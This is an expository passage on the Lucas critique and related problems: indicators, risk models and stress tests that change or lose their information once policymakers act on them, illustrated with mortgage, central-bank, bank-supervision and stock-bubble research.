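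Lucas concluded that economists can evaluate only policy rules that the public understands, not a series of unannounced decisions. If policymakers want to forecast how citizens will respond, they must take them "into their confidence". He acknowledged that this did not prove that fixed rules work better than case-by-case judgement. A wise official might do better than any rule, but nobody could use a model to show this in advance.

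### How the critique differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is about a quantity that an authority tries to control. British banks that moved business out of £M3 were avoiding a penalty, whereas the brickmakers use what they know about the policy to run their businesses. Nobody rewards or punishes them for the inflation rate, and the inflation figures remain accurate. The £M3 equation that failed after the 1971 reform arguably fits the Lucas critique better than Goodhart's law, because Britain had no money target yet and the banks were responding to new rules.

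The critique is also more specific, because an economist who knows β and the two variances can use Lucas's model to calculate the new relationship before the policy changes. The old method can err in either direction. It exaggerated the benefits of inflation but underestimated the effect of a temporary tax credit.

### Whether it matters in practice

Most Keynesian economists accepted the logic of the Lucas critique. Franco Modigliani, co-author of one of the 1954 papers on public prediction, said in an interview that he did not object in principle to taking people's reactions into account. He did object to rational expectations, because he thought very few people knew what the growth of the money supply meant. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that Lawrence Klein, who had built some of the models Lucas attacked, thought the remedy was circular, because economists used their model to work out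 what people expected and then used those expectations to estimate the model. Klein wanted fresh evidence on how people actually form expectations.

These objections weaken Lucas's remedy more than his diagnosis. If the brickmakers close only half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, output will be 2% above normal in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.5% in the third. The old equation still fails, but more slowly. Slow learning matters to a government, which here gains a total of about 4% of one year's output in return for permanently higher inflation. Lucas complained that people who looked only at the first few quarters ignored the later harm.

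Other critics asked for evidence. Sergi notes that the 1976 paper contains no statistical test, although Lucas insisted in a 1981 letter that his three worked examples were empirical evidence. Alan Blinder, a younger Keynesian, complained that people shouted "Lucas critique!" to end a conversation, and said that "the empirical case is yet to be made". Christopher Sims argued that governments rarely change their rules and mostly make decisions within existing ones, which he thought the traditional models handled well.

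A natural test came in 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman of the US Federal Reserve and sharply tightened monetary policy. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* (1984), Blanchard used data from before the change to estimate a standard Phillips curve and a standard equation linking long-term interest rates to short-term ones, then re-estimated both with the later years included. The interest-rate equation shifted substantially, but Blanchard found little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least up to 1982.

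One would expect roughly this if bond traders revise their forecasts daily while wages and prices adjust more slowly, or if many people at first doubted that Volcker would persist. Longer records support Lucas more strongly. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied annual data for Britain from 1857 and the United States from 1892, both up to 1987. They found large shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two biggest came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system, which tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold, broke down from the late 1960s. Those changes in the monetary system were much larger and more lasting than three years of tight money.

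Neil Ericsson and John Irons reached the opposite conclusion in 1995, rejecting the critique's practical relevance. They collected the journal articles that cited Lucas's paper and sorted them by whether they tested its claim or simply assumed it. They belonged to a school of statisticians who look for "superexogeneity", which an equation has if its coefficients stay the same when the variables that feed into it start to behave differently. For example, if the coefficients of a spending equation stay the same after a large change in how incomes move, the critique does not apply to it.

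An equation can also pass such a test because the policy change was small or there were few data. In 2010, Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico raised another problem, challenging several earlier studies, including Blanchard's and a 2005 paper by Glenn Rudebusch. The usual tests assume that random errors are the same size before and after the policy change, and they can mislead when the size changes. Once Lubik and Surico allowed for this, they found the critique "alive and well". So passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee that an old equation will hold under a new policy, especially if the new policy is a bigger change than any in the data.

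### Doubts about "deep" parameters

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from "deep" parameters, which are numbers they thought no policy would alter, such as people's patience or the productivity of machines. Several central banks later adopted models of this type, and Sergi quotes staff reports from Israel and Switzerland that present them as a way to escape the critique.

The claim is hard to check. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's influential 1982 model had no government policy in it, yet they suggested economists could use it to evaluate policy rules, because tastes and technology would not change. Other economists then borrowed its numbers for models that did include policy. Beth Ingram and Eric Leeper objected in 1990 that if policy affects people's decisions, numbers from a model without policy already include the effects of policy and will change when policy does.

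Prices are a clearer case. Central-bank models often assume that a fixed share of firms, say a quarter, can change their prices in each three-month period. With inflation at 2%, a price left alone for a year falls about 2% behind the general price level. With inflation at 20%, it falls about 17% behind, and the firm would surely change it sooner. The share of firms that change prices therefore depends on the policy rule, even though the model treats it as fixed.

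The same doubt applies to β in the brickmakers' example. If a new policy made prices swing more widely, brickmakers might build larger storage yards, which would make it easier to shift production from one year to another. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) raises the broader possibility that relationships at the level of individual people and firms depend on the state of the whole economy.

Economists disagree about how to respond to the Lucas critique. Charles Plosser, who helped develop models in the Kydland and Prescott tradition, argued in 2012 that the sticky prices in newer models needed deeper foundations. David Hendry and John Muellbauer objected to this kind of reasoning in 2018, saying that deriving an equation from rational choices does not guarantee its stability, and that an equation without such a derivation may be stable. Their argument is stronger, because whether a number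 stays the same when policy changes depends on how people behave, and a derivation can only suggest which numbers might be stable.

### Mortgage models that failed to predict defaults

The critique also applies to statistical warnings. A costly example comes from the American mortgage market, where investors, rating agencies and regulators used models to estimate how many borrowers would default. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that these models failed partly because lenders had changed how they chose borrowers.

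A lender that will keep a loan has good reason to look beyond the application form. A loan officer may learn in an interview that the applicant is about to lose her job, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Investors who buy the loan later can't verify these things, so they base their price on what they can check, mainly the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore has little reason to pay for the interview.

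A lender might have 100 applicants with the same credit score, of whom 80 have a 5% chance of default and 20 have a 55% chance. Only an interview can tell them apart. If the lender interviews them all and rejects the risky 20, it can expect 5% of its loans to default. If it skips the interviews and lends to everyone, it can expect 15%. The default rate for the same score is then three times as high, even though nobody has falsified a score.

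Rajan and colleagues tested this on American subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) issued between 1997 and 2006. Their data covered more than 90% of the subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors. Over the decade, lenders went from selling about 30% of new subprime loans to selling almost 85%. In their 2009 draft, they reported that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. This suggests that lenders had come to set rates mostly on facts that investors could see.

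They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. For loans issued in 2004, the model predicted about 6% and the actual figure was 13.9%. The gap widened to 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans. When they updated the model each year with all the earlier loans, these last two gaps shrank to 8.3 and 15.1 points.

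Falling house prices explain part of this, but they can't explain the errors for loans from 2004 or earlier, because national prices stayed at or above their level of two years earlier until August 2007. When Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known, about half of the error remained.

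The pattern of errors is stronger evidence than their size. If lenders had stopped collecting information that investors couldn't see, the model's errors should be largest where that information had mattered most. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios and, from 2003, for borrowers who had provided little documentation of their income or assets. As a check, the researchers used the earliest loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most of their loans. The average error was close to zero.

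The researchers did not know how much each lender sold on, so they relied on changes across the whole market, but other things changed in those years too. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied loans from 2004 to 2016, including many that lenders had kept, and found that default models could also be very inaccurate after 2008. By then the private market in which lenders had sold subprime loans had almost disappeared, so its growth can't be the general explanation. They point instead to changes in how the facts on a loan application relate to later events that trigger default. For example, a small deposit is riskier when house prices are about to fall.

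Their finding shows that a default model can fail even when lenders don't change their behavior, but it does not explain why the earlier errors were concentrated among poorly documented borrowers. Both causes probably operated before the crisis. Kiefer and Mayock also tested a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and it also lost accuracy quickly. Training on loans from both good and bad times generally made the traditional model more stable but did little to stabilize the random forest.

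Regulators had a particular reason to worry about this. If they let banks hold less capital against loans that a model rates as safe, banks will want high ratings, regardless of what the loan officer could have found out. The rating then also becomes a target, and Goodhart's law adds to the problem that Lucas described.

### Comparing policies without a full model

Economists who distrust deep parameters can try to estimate a new rule's effects from past surprises. Central banks sometimes raise interest rates by more than their usual behaviour would imply, and economists can measure what happens next. Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995 to imitate a new rule by adding a surprise in every period, each just large enough to bring interest rates to the level the rule would have set. But the people in this calculation are surprised every time and never come to expect the new rule, so the method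 remains open to the Lucas critique.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, put all the surprises at the start, using "news shocks" in which people learn today about future interest rates. By combining the effects of several such shocks, an economist can reproduce the whole path of interest rates that people would expect under the new rule.

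For example, suppose a new rule would raise interest rates by one point this year and half a point next year. One past surprise raised rates by a point for a single year and lowered output by 0.4%. Another raised them by half a point for two years and lowered output by 0.6%. Half of the first surprise plus all of the second gives the required path, so the rule should lower output by 0.2% + 0.6%, or 0.8%. In practice the rule responds to inflation and output, which the surprises also affect, so McKay and Wolf look for a combination of surprises under which interest rates, inflation and output together satisfy the rule.

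The method assumes, first, that effects are proportional, so a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. Second, it assumes that people respond only to the interest rates they expect, whether those rates come from a rule or from a departure from it. Under these assumptions, the Lucas critique does not apply to the answer, and researchers do not need to know the structural parameters. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models satisfy the second assumption.

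An exact answer would require a separate surprise for every future period, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore chose the mix that came closest to the new rule. They used two well-known series of American interest-rate surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual, to estimate how the economy would respond to a shock that reduces investment under five different policies. They could match four of the policies quite accurately, including a target for total spending in the economy, but not a policy of holding interest rates fixed. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, have since examined the method and its use of news shocks more closely.

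The method suits changes in how a central bank responds to booms and recessions. McKay and Wolf say it is less suitable for a change in the inflation target, and that their second assumption fails in models where people have to infer what they can't observe, as the brickmakers do. The method therefore can't settle Lucas's original question of what happens when a government chooses permanently higher inflation.

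## From 1997: warning signals that regulators act on

When monetary aggregates proved unreliable as early signs of inflation, central banks looked for others, such as private economists' forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considered a central bank that adjusts its policy until private forecasters expect inflation to be on target. They showed that this approach typically has no equilibrium, meaning no combination of policy and forecasts in which each is correct given the other.

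However, forecasters take the bank's policy into account. If they know that the bank will offset every threat of inflation they report, the correct forecast is always that inflation will be on target. And if every forecast equals the target, the bank can't tell from the forecasts when there is a threat to offset. The forecasts lose information because the central bank responds to them effectively. This happens even though the forecasters are honest and, unlike the British banks that distorted £M3, have no penalty to avoid.

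### A forecast that the central bank offsets

Woodford's *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* (1994) had already given a simpler example. A private forecaster can see the inflationary pressure, but the central bank sees only the forecast. Apart from random variation, inflation exceeds the target by the amount of that pressure minus the amount by which the bank reduces inflation.

Suppose the pressure is 2 points, so that a forecast of 2 points above target is correct if the bank ignores it. If the bank instead lowers inflation by one point for each point forecast, a forecast of 2 is too high, because the bank will bring inflation down to the target, and a forecast of 0 is too low, because the bank will do nothing. The correct forecast is 1. The bank then learns that a forecast of 1 means 2 points of pressure, so it doubles its response. That lowers the correct forecast to two thirds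 of a point, so the doubled response is also too weak, and the adjustment never ends.

In general, if the pressure is s and the bank takes off λ points for each point forecast, the correct forecast is f = s/(1 + λ). To hit its target, the bank must take off all of s, so λ must equal s/f. But s/f equals 1 + λ when the forecast is correct, so no value of λ lets the bank hit its target.

The bank can get close to its target by responding very strongly to the forecast. If λ is 99, the forecaster publishes 0.02 and inflation is only 0.02 points too high. But if the forecast is off by 0.1 points, inflation moves by 9.9 points. Woodford remarks that such a policy gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

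He also examined a signal from the bond market, the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates, which a central bank might use to detect changes in how much money people want to hold. As the bank responds more strongly, prices and output fluctuate less, but the signal shrinks in the same proportion. With the numbers in Woodford's illustration, the bank can remove up to about 40% of the fluctuations. If it responds more strongly still, expectations of inflation can become self-fulfilling. People expect prices to rise, interest rates move as they would if the demand for money had grown, and the bank supplies the extra money that makes prices rise.

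Woodford concluded that a central bank should prefer indicators that measure the causes of inflation to those that reflect what people expect. A shortage of factory workers, for example, will put upward pressure on prices whether or not anyone has noticed it. But a bond yield signals future inflation only if traders see the danger and expect the central bank not to prevent it.

Past data are a poor guide to which indicators are useful. If the bank could see the pressure itself and offset it exactly, only chance would move inflation. A statistician would then find no connection between the pressure and later inflation, and a useful indicator would look worthless, as with the hospital alarm, because the bank had acted on it successfully.

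Bernanke and Woodford recommended that central banks rely on an explicit model of the economy, though private forecasts might still contain useful information. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, objected that neither the central bank nor any private forecaster knows the true model, so the bank should combine its own forecast with theirs. This is compatible with the 1997 result, since a bank with its own evidence about inflation can learn from private forecasts but cannot substitute them for that evidence.

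A milder version of the problem arises whenever a central bank persuades people that it will keep inflation under control. In *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, Morris and Shin (2005) compare the economy to a mirror in which a successful central bank increasingly sees its own reflection. They cite a study of five countries with inflation targets (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom), where forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead no longer responded to actual inflation. Forecasts that hardly move can't give much warning, but their stability was mostly good news, since firms and workers who trust the target are less likely to push up prices and wages after one bad year.

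Markets can also overreact to a number because the authorities watch it. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began to put more weight on the growth of the money supply. Morris and Shin report that the variance of changes in a short-term interest rate in the hour and a half around the Fed's Friday afternoon announcements of the money supply figures rose more than thirtyfold after the change. Interest rates were more volatile in general after 1979, so the new policy's effect on how traders read the figures probably explains only part of the increase.

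### Bank prices as triggers for rescue

In the late 1990s some economists proposed that bank supervisors act automatically on market prices. One suggestion was to use subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors and most other creditors. Investors therefore have good reason to worry about the bank's health, and they demand a higher yield when they think the bank might fail.

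Birchler and Facchinetti (2007), in *Self-Destroying Prophecies*, describe how a supervisor's response to a warning signal could prevent the signal from appearing. Suppose the supervisor promises to make a bank raise new capital whenever the yield on its subordinated debt is 5 percentage points above a government bond's, and the new capital always saves the bank. Investors who expect the rescue will not demand 5 extra points from a bank that is about to become safe. The yield therefore never reaches the trigger, and the supervisor never acts. Without the new capital, however, the bank may fail, so investors should have demanded the higher yield after all.

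Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analysed a regulator's choice of whether to intervene. In a simple version, a bank's shares are worth 40, 70 or 100 if the regulator leaves it alone. Traders know which, but the regulator sees only the share price. Intervention would add 30 in each case. Because it is costly, the regulator thinks it worthwhile only when the shares would otherwise be worth 40.

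| Value without intervention | Price if nobody expects intervention | Price if traders expect intervention only in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If traders expect the regulator to make the right decision, the price is 70 in both the bad case and the middle case, and the regulator can't tell them apart. If the regulator always intervenes at 70, the middle bank's shares are worth 100 at that price, so nobody will sell them for 70. But at a price of 100 the regulator doesn't intervene, and the shares are worth only 70. If the regulator never intervenes at 70, the same problem arises for the bad bank. Its shares are worth 40 if they trade at 70, but 70 if they trade at 40, because the regulator intervenes at the lower price.

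Intervening at random does not help. If a given price leads to intervention with probability q, the shares are worth 40 + 30q in the bad case and 70 + 30q in the middle case, so the two cases can't both have that price. But if the prices differ, the regulator can distinguish the cases and will intervene only in the bad one, which makes both prices 70 again. There is no fixed point, as with the regulator who took full action at a forecast of 50%. Bond and colleagues suggest that in practice dealers might refuse to quote a price.

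Some evidence suggests that expected rescues affect prices in this way. Birchler and Facchinetti cite a 2001 study of American banks' bonds by Robert DeYoung, Mark Flannery and others. When examiners gave a troubled bank an unexpectedly poor rating, its bonds rose in value, apparently because investors expected the supervisors to step in. Other studies had found that the prices of banks' securities contain information supervisors lack. But Birchler and Facchinetti point out that supervisors probably paid little attention to prices in the years those studies covered. The Lucas critique therefore applies, and prices may become less informative once supervisors act on them.

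Intervention can also discourage traders from finding out about weak banks. In *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) show that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know when a government acts on the price. Suppose a trader discovers that shares selling for 70 are worth only 40, and sells them short. If her selling lowers the price and prompts a rescue that adds 30, the shares are worth the 70 she sold them for, and she earns nothing from her research.

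### Ways to restore the information

The most reliable remedy is for the regulator to have its own information about the bank. Suppose bank values range from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants to intervene below 55. Intervention still adds 30. A share price of 75 means that the bank is worth either 45 and investors expect intervention, or 75 and they don't. The regulator's examiners estimate the bank's value at 50 and are never wrong by more than 15, so the true value is between 35 and 65. That range alone doesn't show whether the bank is below 55, and neither does the price, but the range rules out 75, so the regulator can conclude that the bank is worth 45.

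For this to work every time, the examiners' largest possible error must be less than 15, half of what intervention adds in this example. If intervention added only 10, the two possible values would be closer together, and the error would have to be less than 5. Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices and inspections complement each other, which weakens the case for saving money on inspections by watching the market.

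An estimate that only just meets this standard still leaves room for mistakes. If traders think the regulator may intervene in a bank slightly above the line, that bank's price rises to match a weaker bank's. The regulator then can't always tell the two banks apart, and sometimes intervenes in the stronger one, as traders expected. The mistake is too much intervention when the regulator uses share prices, but it can be too little when it uses debt prices. A regulator that watches both prices avoids these mistakes if its estimate meets the standard.

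Another solution is a market in the intervention itself. In the example of the three banks, traders could buy a ticket that pays 1 if the regulator intervenes and nothing otherwise. The bad bank and the middle bank would both have a share price of 70, but the ticket would trade at 1 for the bad bank and 0 for the middle bank. This works no matter how poor the regulator's own information is. It does require that everyone can verify whether the regulator intervened, but supervisors often prefer to put pressure on a bank quietly.

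The kind of intervention also matters. If the regulator sells a failing bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, the shareholders lose. In the three-bank example, if this lowered the value of the worst bank's shares by 10 instead of raising it by 30, the prices would be 30, 70 and 100, and the regulator could identify each case from the price alone.

Birchler and Facchinetti propose a graded response. Suppose everyone knows that the supervisor always halves a bank's risk of failure. If investors demand an extra yield of about 3%, they expect a 3% risk after the supervisor acts, so the risk without action must be 6%. The supervisor can infer the original risk from the yield as long as riskier banks remain somewhat riskier after it acts. If it cut every bank's risk to the same level, investors would demand the same extra yield from all of them, and the supervisor could not tell which had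 been riskier.

This solution fails if supervisors dislike intervening at all, perhaps because a public intervention could embarrass them or frighten depositors. They will then wait until the danger is serious and act strongly, so their response jumps instead of rising gradually. An all-or-nothing threshold for a bond yield or an AI model's capabilities produces the same kind of jump. Economists had recommended automatic triggers because supervisors hesitate, but in this model that hesitation makes the price hard to interpret.

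Birchler and Facchinetti therefore suggest changing the debt. When the supervisor intervened, it would also reduce what the bank owes one class of bondholders, by just enough to cancel their gain from the intervention. If intervention cut the risk of failure from 6% to 3%, the bank would owe them 0.94/0.97, or about 96.9%, of the original amount. A bond that promised $100 would then be worth 97% of $96.90, or $94, the same as without intervention, so its price would still reflect the original 6% risk. The supervisor would need legal power to impose the loss, and the bondholders would probably object.

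### Risk models and the credit gap

In 2002 Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when used for regulation. He was writing about models of value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. International rules had begun to let large banks use such models to calculate the capital they needed for their trading.

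Suppose a bank owns $10 billion of shares and its model estimates a one-in-a-hundred daily loss of 2%, or $200 million, the most its capital allows. If the market becomes twice as volatile, the estimate doubles to $400 million, and the bank must find more capital or sell half its shares. One bank can sell without much effect on the market. If most large banks use similar models and sell together, prices fall further and volatility rises again, which raises the loss estimates and leads to more sales. The data behind the models came from a time when banks did not all have to sell at once.

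Danielsson (2025), in *Financial Risk Forecasting*, says that prices both reflect the value of assets and force people to act. He compares the result to a crowd on a swaying bridge, whose members shift their weight to steady themselves and push the bridge further. A bank can also lower its value at risk without becoming safer. For example, it can sell insurance against events that happen on one day in 200, which brings in income but doesn't show up in a measure of the one-in-a-hundred loss. Saying that the models "break down" is too strong for ordinary days, when few banks are near their limits, but they are likely to fail in a crisis, when regulators most need them.

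The credit-to-GDP gap is a slower signal. It measures how far a country's total private debt, as a percentage of national income, is above its long-run trend. Researchers had found that the gap tended to be large before banking crises, and in 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, made it a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. The suggested amount is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises steadily to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. If debt is 150% of national income and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested amount is 1.25%.

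This design avoids some of the trouble with bank prices. The response is graded, and the gap measures debt that people have already taken on, so it does not shrink just because traders expect a rescue. National authorities can also depart from the guide, which makes it harder for banks to plan around it. But lenders outside the requirement may take over some of the business. And if the extra capital prevents crises, large gaps will look like false alarms. To learn whether the gap still works, authorities will have to check whether banks lost more on their loans after large gaps, even where no bank failed.

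### Stress tests

In a stress test, a regulator calculates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. The Federal Reserve uses the results, in part, to set capital requirements for large American banks. If the test shows a bank's capital falling from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8%, the bank must hold roughly 4 percentage points more than the basic minimum. Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) describes that year's scenario, in which unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

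For years the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models in general terms and kept important details secret, but the results were still predictable. In 2015 Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the projected losses for banks that took part in both the 2013 and 2014 tests, and found them almost perfectly correlated. Some correlation is expected, because a bank's loans change little in a year. But a test that mostly repeats last year's result adds little information, and banks can learn from past results which loans lead to high projected losses. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

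Large banks wanted to see the models for a different reason. The plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit complained that the opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified results (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations. It also proposed to publish the scenarios for comment every year. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that the Board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

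On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios for that year's stress test that were close to its October proposals. It also voted to leave each bank's stress-related capital requirement unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models that took public comments into account. The wider disclosure plan remained open for comment until 21 February.

The argument for publishing the stress-test models is that it would make the Federal Reserve more accountable. A coefficient in a model can raise a bank's required capital by billions of dollars, and neither the bank nor the public can challenge it if they can't see it. Bowman argued that disclosure would also make the models fairer and more effective, since outsiders might find errors that the Federal Reserve's staff had missed.

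Opponents fear that banks will game the test. Suppose office loans and car loans would each lose 6% in a severe recession, but the model predicts 8% for office loans and 4% for car loans. A bank that moves $20 billion from office loans to car loans cuts its projected loss by $800 million without becoming any safer. If every large bank does the same, they will hold similar loans, and a collapse in car lending will threaten all of them at once. The Federal Reserve used to give both dangers as reasons for secrecy.

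Public comments could correct some of these errors, but probably not evenly. Banks have an incentive to complain that 8% is too high for office loans, but not to point out that 4% is too low for car loans. Unless academics or other outsiders identify the figures that are too low, the comments will tend to make the test easier.

Accountability is still a strong argument for publishing the models, especially since secrecy did little to keep the results unpredictable. The Federal Reserve could publish them in full and still prevent some of the gaming if it revealed each year's scenario only after the date on which it records the banks' loans, and varied the scenarios much more from year to year. Banks could then check the calculations but would find it harder to choose loans to suit the next test. They could still exploit an error that lowered projected losses in every scenario, so the Federal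 Reserve would have to compare the models' predictions with actual losses on the loans that banks had rushed to buy.

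## From 2000: evidence on whether crashes can be forecast

If traders bring foreseeable crashes forward, skilled investors should sell overpriced shares as soon as they recognise the overpricing. The technology boom of the late 1990s was a good test of this. By one estimate, internet share prices at the peak made sense only if the average company's earnings grew faster than those of some of the fastest-growing companies in history and investors accepted no return for decades.

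### Hedge funds in the technology boom

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examines how hedge funds behaved. These lightly regulated investment funds can borrow and sell short, and their managers are probably as close as any investors to the clever traders of the theory. Brunnermeier and Nagel quote Fama's 1965 suggestion that such traders might cause bubbles to burst "before they really get under way".

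The study used quarterly reports of shareholdings from 53 hedge fund managers between 1998 and 2000. It defined technology shares as those of the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares roughly quadrupled in value in the two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000. At the peak, hedge funds had 31% of their shareholdings in this group, which made up 21% of the market. They had raised that proportion from 16% to 29% in one quarter of 1999.

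The reports leave out short positions, so the funds could have had unreported bets against technology shares. To check this, Brunnermeier and Nagel compared the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. Most types of fund did better when technology shares beat the market. The exception was funds that specialised in short selling, and even they did not bet specifically against technology shares until the second half of 1999.

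Two well-known firms took opposite approaches to technology shares. Soros Fund Management's chief investment officer said the firm had predicted the bubble's collapse too early. In the third quarter of 1999 it raised technology from less than 20% of its shareholdings to about 60%, and clients gave it more money. Tiger Management refused to buy. Clients of one of its main funds withdrew about a quarter of the fund's assets in the last three months of 1999, and in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Tiger announced that it would close the fund. Tiger's experience closely matched Shleifer and Vishny's 1997 model of impatient clients.

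Trades in individual shares suggest that the funds that bought had noticed the bubble. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling afterwards. Their technology holdings also beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, though luck could explain some of this because there were only 12 quarters of data. All the funds together owned about 0.3% of the American stock market, so they probably could not have burst the bubble if they had tried. Their behaviour fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which traders who recognise a bubble stay in while they expect others to do the same.

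### 3Com and Palm

Proving that a share is overpriced is usually hard because nobody knows what the company will earn. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, studied a case in which simple arithmetic seemed enough to prove it. On 2 March 2000, the computer network equipment maker 3Com sold the public about 5% of Palm, its hand-held computer subsidiary. 3Com planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share.

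Palm closed at $95.06 that day, which implied a price of at least $145 for 3Com, but 3Com closed at $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion, although 3Com was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the anomaly the next day, yet it lasted for 47 trading days. Lamont and Thaler looked at 18 share sales of this kind between 1996 and 2000 and found that in six, the implied value of the rest of the parent company was clearly negative.

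Anyone who read about the gap could forecast that Palm would fall relative to 3Com by the time 3Com handed over the shares. Although this forecast was public and had a rough date, traders did not close the gap at once, and the forecast came true.

Traders would have had to sell Palm short, but few shares were available to borrow. Short sales eventually reached 147.6% of the Palm shares that 3Com had sold to the public, which is possible because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again. Traders could also imitate a short sale with options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed in advance. On 17 March, when a Palm share cost $55.25, a trader using options that ran until November could in effect sell one short for only about $39.

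Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) argue in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* that the prices were rational. Owners of Palm shares could lend them to short sellers for fees of up to 60% a year, but 3Com could not lend the shares it still held. In their example, a Palm share costs $100, of which $28 reflects a year of lending fees. A Palm share held by 3Com is then worth $72, so the minimum price of a 3Com share is $108 instead of $150. 3Com's handover of those shares was also uncertain, because it depended on a tax ruling and 3Com's board could cancel it. Cherkes and colleagues cite an earlier study of 84 negative values like 3Com's, where prices failed to converge in 30% of cases.

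This explains well why professional traders left the gap open, but not why anyone held Palm shares without lending them. Somebody always has to, because each share that one investor lends ends up with another. Cherkes and colleagues reply that these owners may have doubted the handover would happen. But Lamont and Thaler had pointed out that investors could use options to get the same exposure to Palm for 23% less than the share price, whether or not the handover went ahead. Some buyers probably didn't know this. On both accounts, the forecast offered no easy profit, which is why it could stay public and correct for weeks.

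### Industries whose share prices doubled

Fama objects that people remember the booms that burst and forget the others. He defines a bubble as a strong, irrational rise in price that implies a predictable strong decline, and he asks for a systematic way to identify one in advance.

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You looked for a rule for forecasting crashes. They searched American data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a return of at least 50% over five years. They recorded the first month in which an industry met these conditions, so an investor could have applied the same rule at the time. They found 40 such run-ups since 1928, and 21 were followed by a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% within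 the next two years.

They repeated the search with other thresholds and with industries in other countries from 1987 to 2012.

| Rise over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups in other countries | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | – | 24% |

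An American industry that had doubled in this way was nearly four times as likely to crash as an industry picked at random. But over the next two years, the 21 that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%, so the average return across all 40 was almost exactly zero, about the same as the whole market's over the same periods.

Fama is right that a doubling in price does not by itself predict that an industry will do worse than the market, but it does predict crashes, as his critics say. Blanchard and Watson had shown in 1982 how both could be true, since investors will hold a share with a known risk of a crash if it rises enough when no crash comes. What happened after these run-ups does not fully fit that explanation. Investors who take a large risk normally expect to earn more than they would on cash, but these investors earned 10% less over two years. Over an average two-year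 period, an industry's shares beat cash by 21%. The results varied so much that the 10% shortfall could be due to chance.

Even a trader who picked only the industries that later crashed would have had trouble making money. After these industries met the test, their prices rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months later. A trader who sold short at 100 would typically have seen the price reach 130. A 40% fall would then take it to 78, for a profit of 22, but only if the trader could bear a loss of 30 first. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999 and rose another 113% over 17 months. The trader also would not have known at 130 whether a crash was coming. Health care shares met the test in April 1978 and gained more than 65% a year on average before they fell seriously in 1981.

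A bank supervisor could still use the rule, since supervisors do not need to time the crash. A 53% chance of a crash is a good reason to ask how much banks have lent against one industry's shares. The rule needs only public price data, so Lucas's remark about the cost of people who can spot bubbles does not apply. But the rule gives many false alarms, and Greenwood and colleagues chose the 100% threshold partly because it picks out famous past bubbles.

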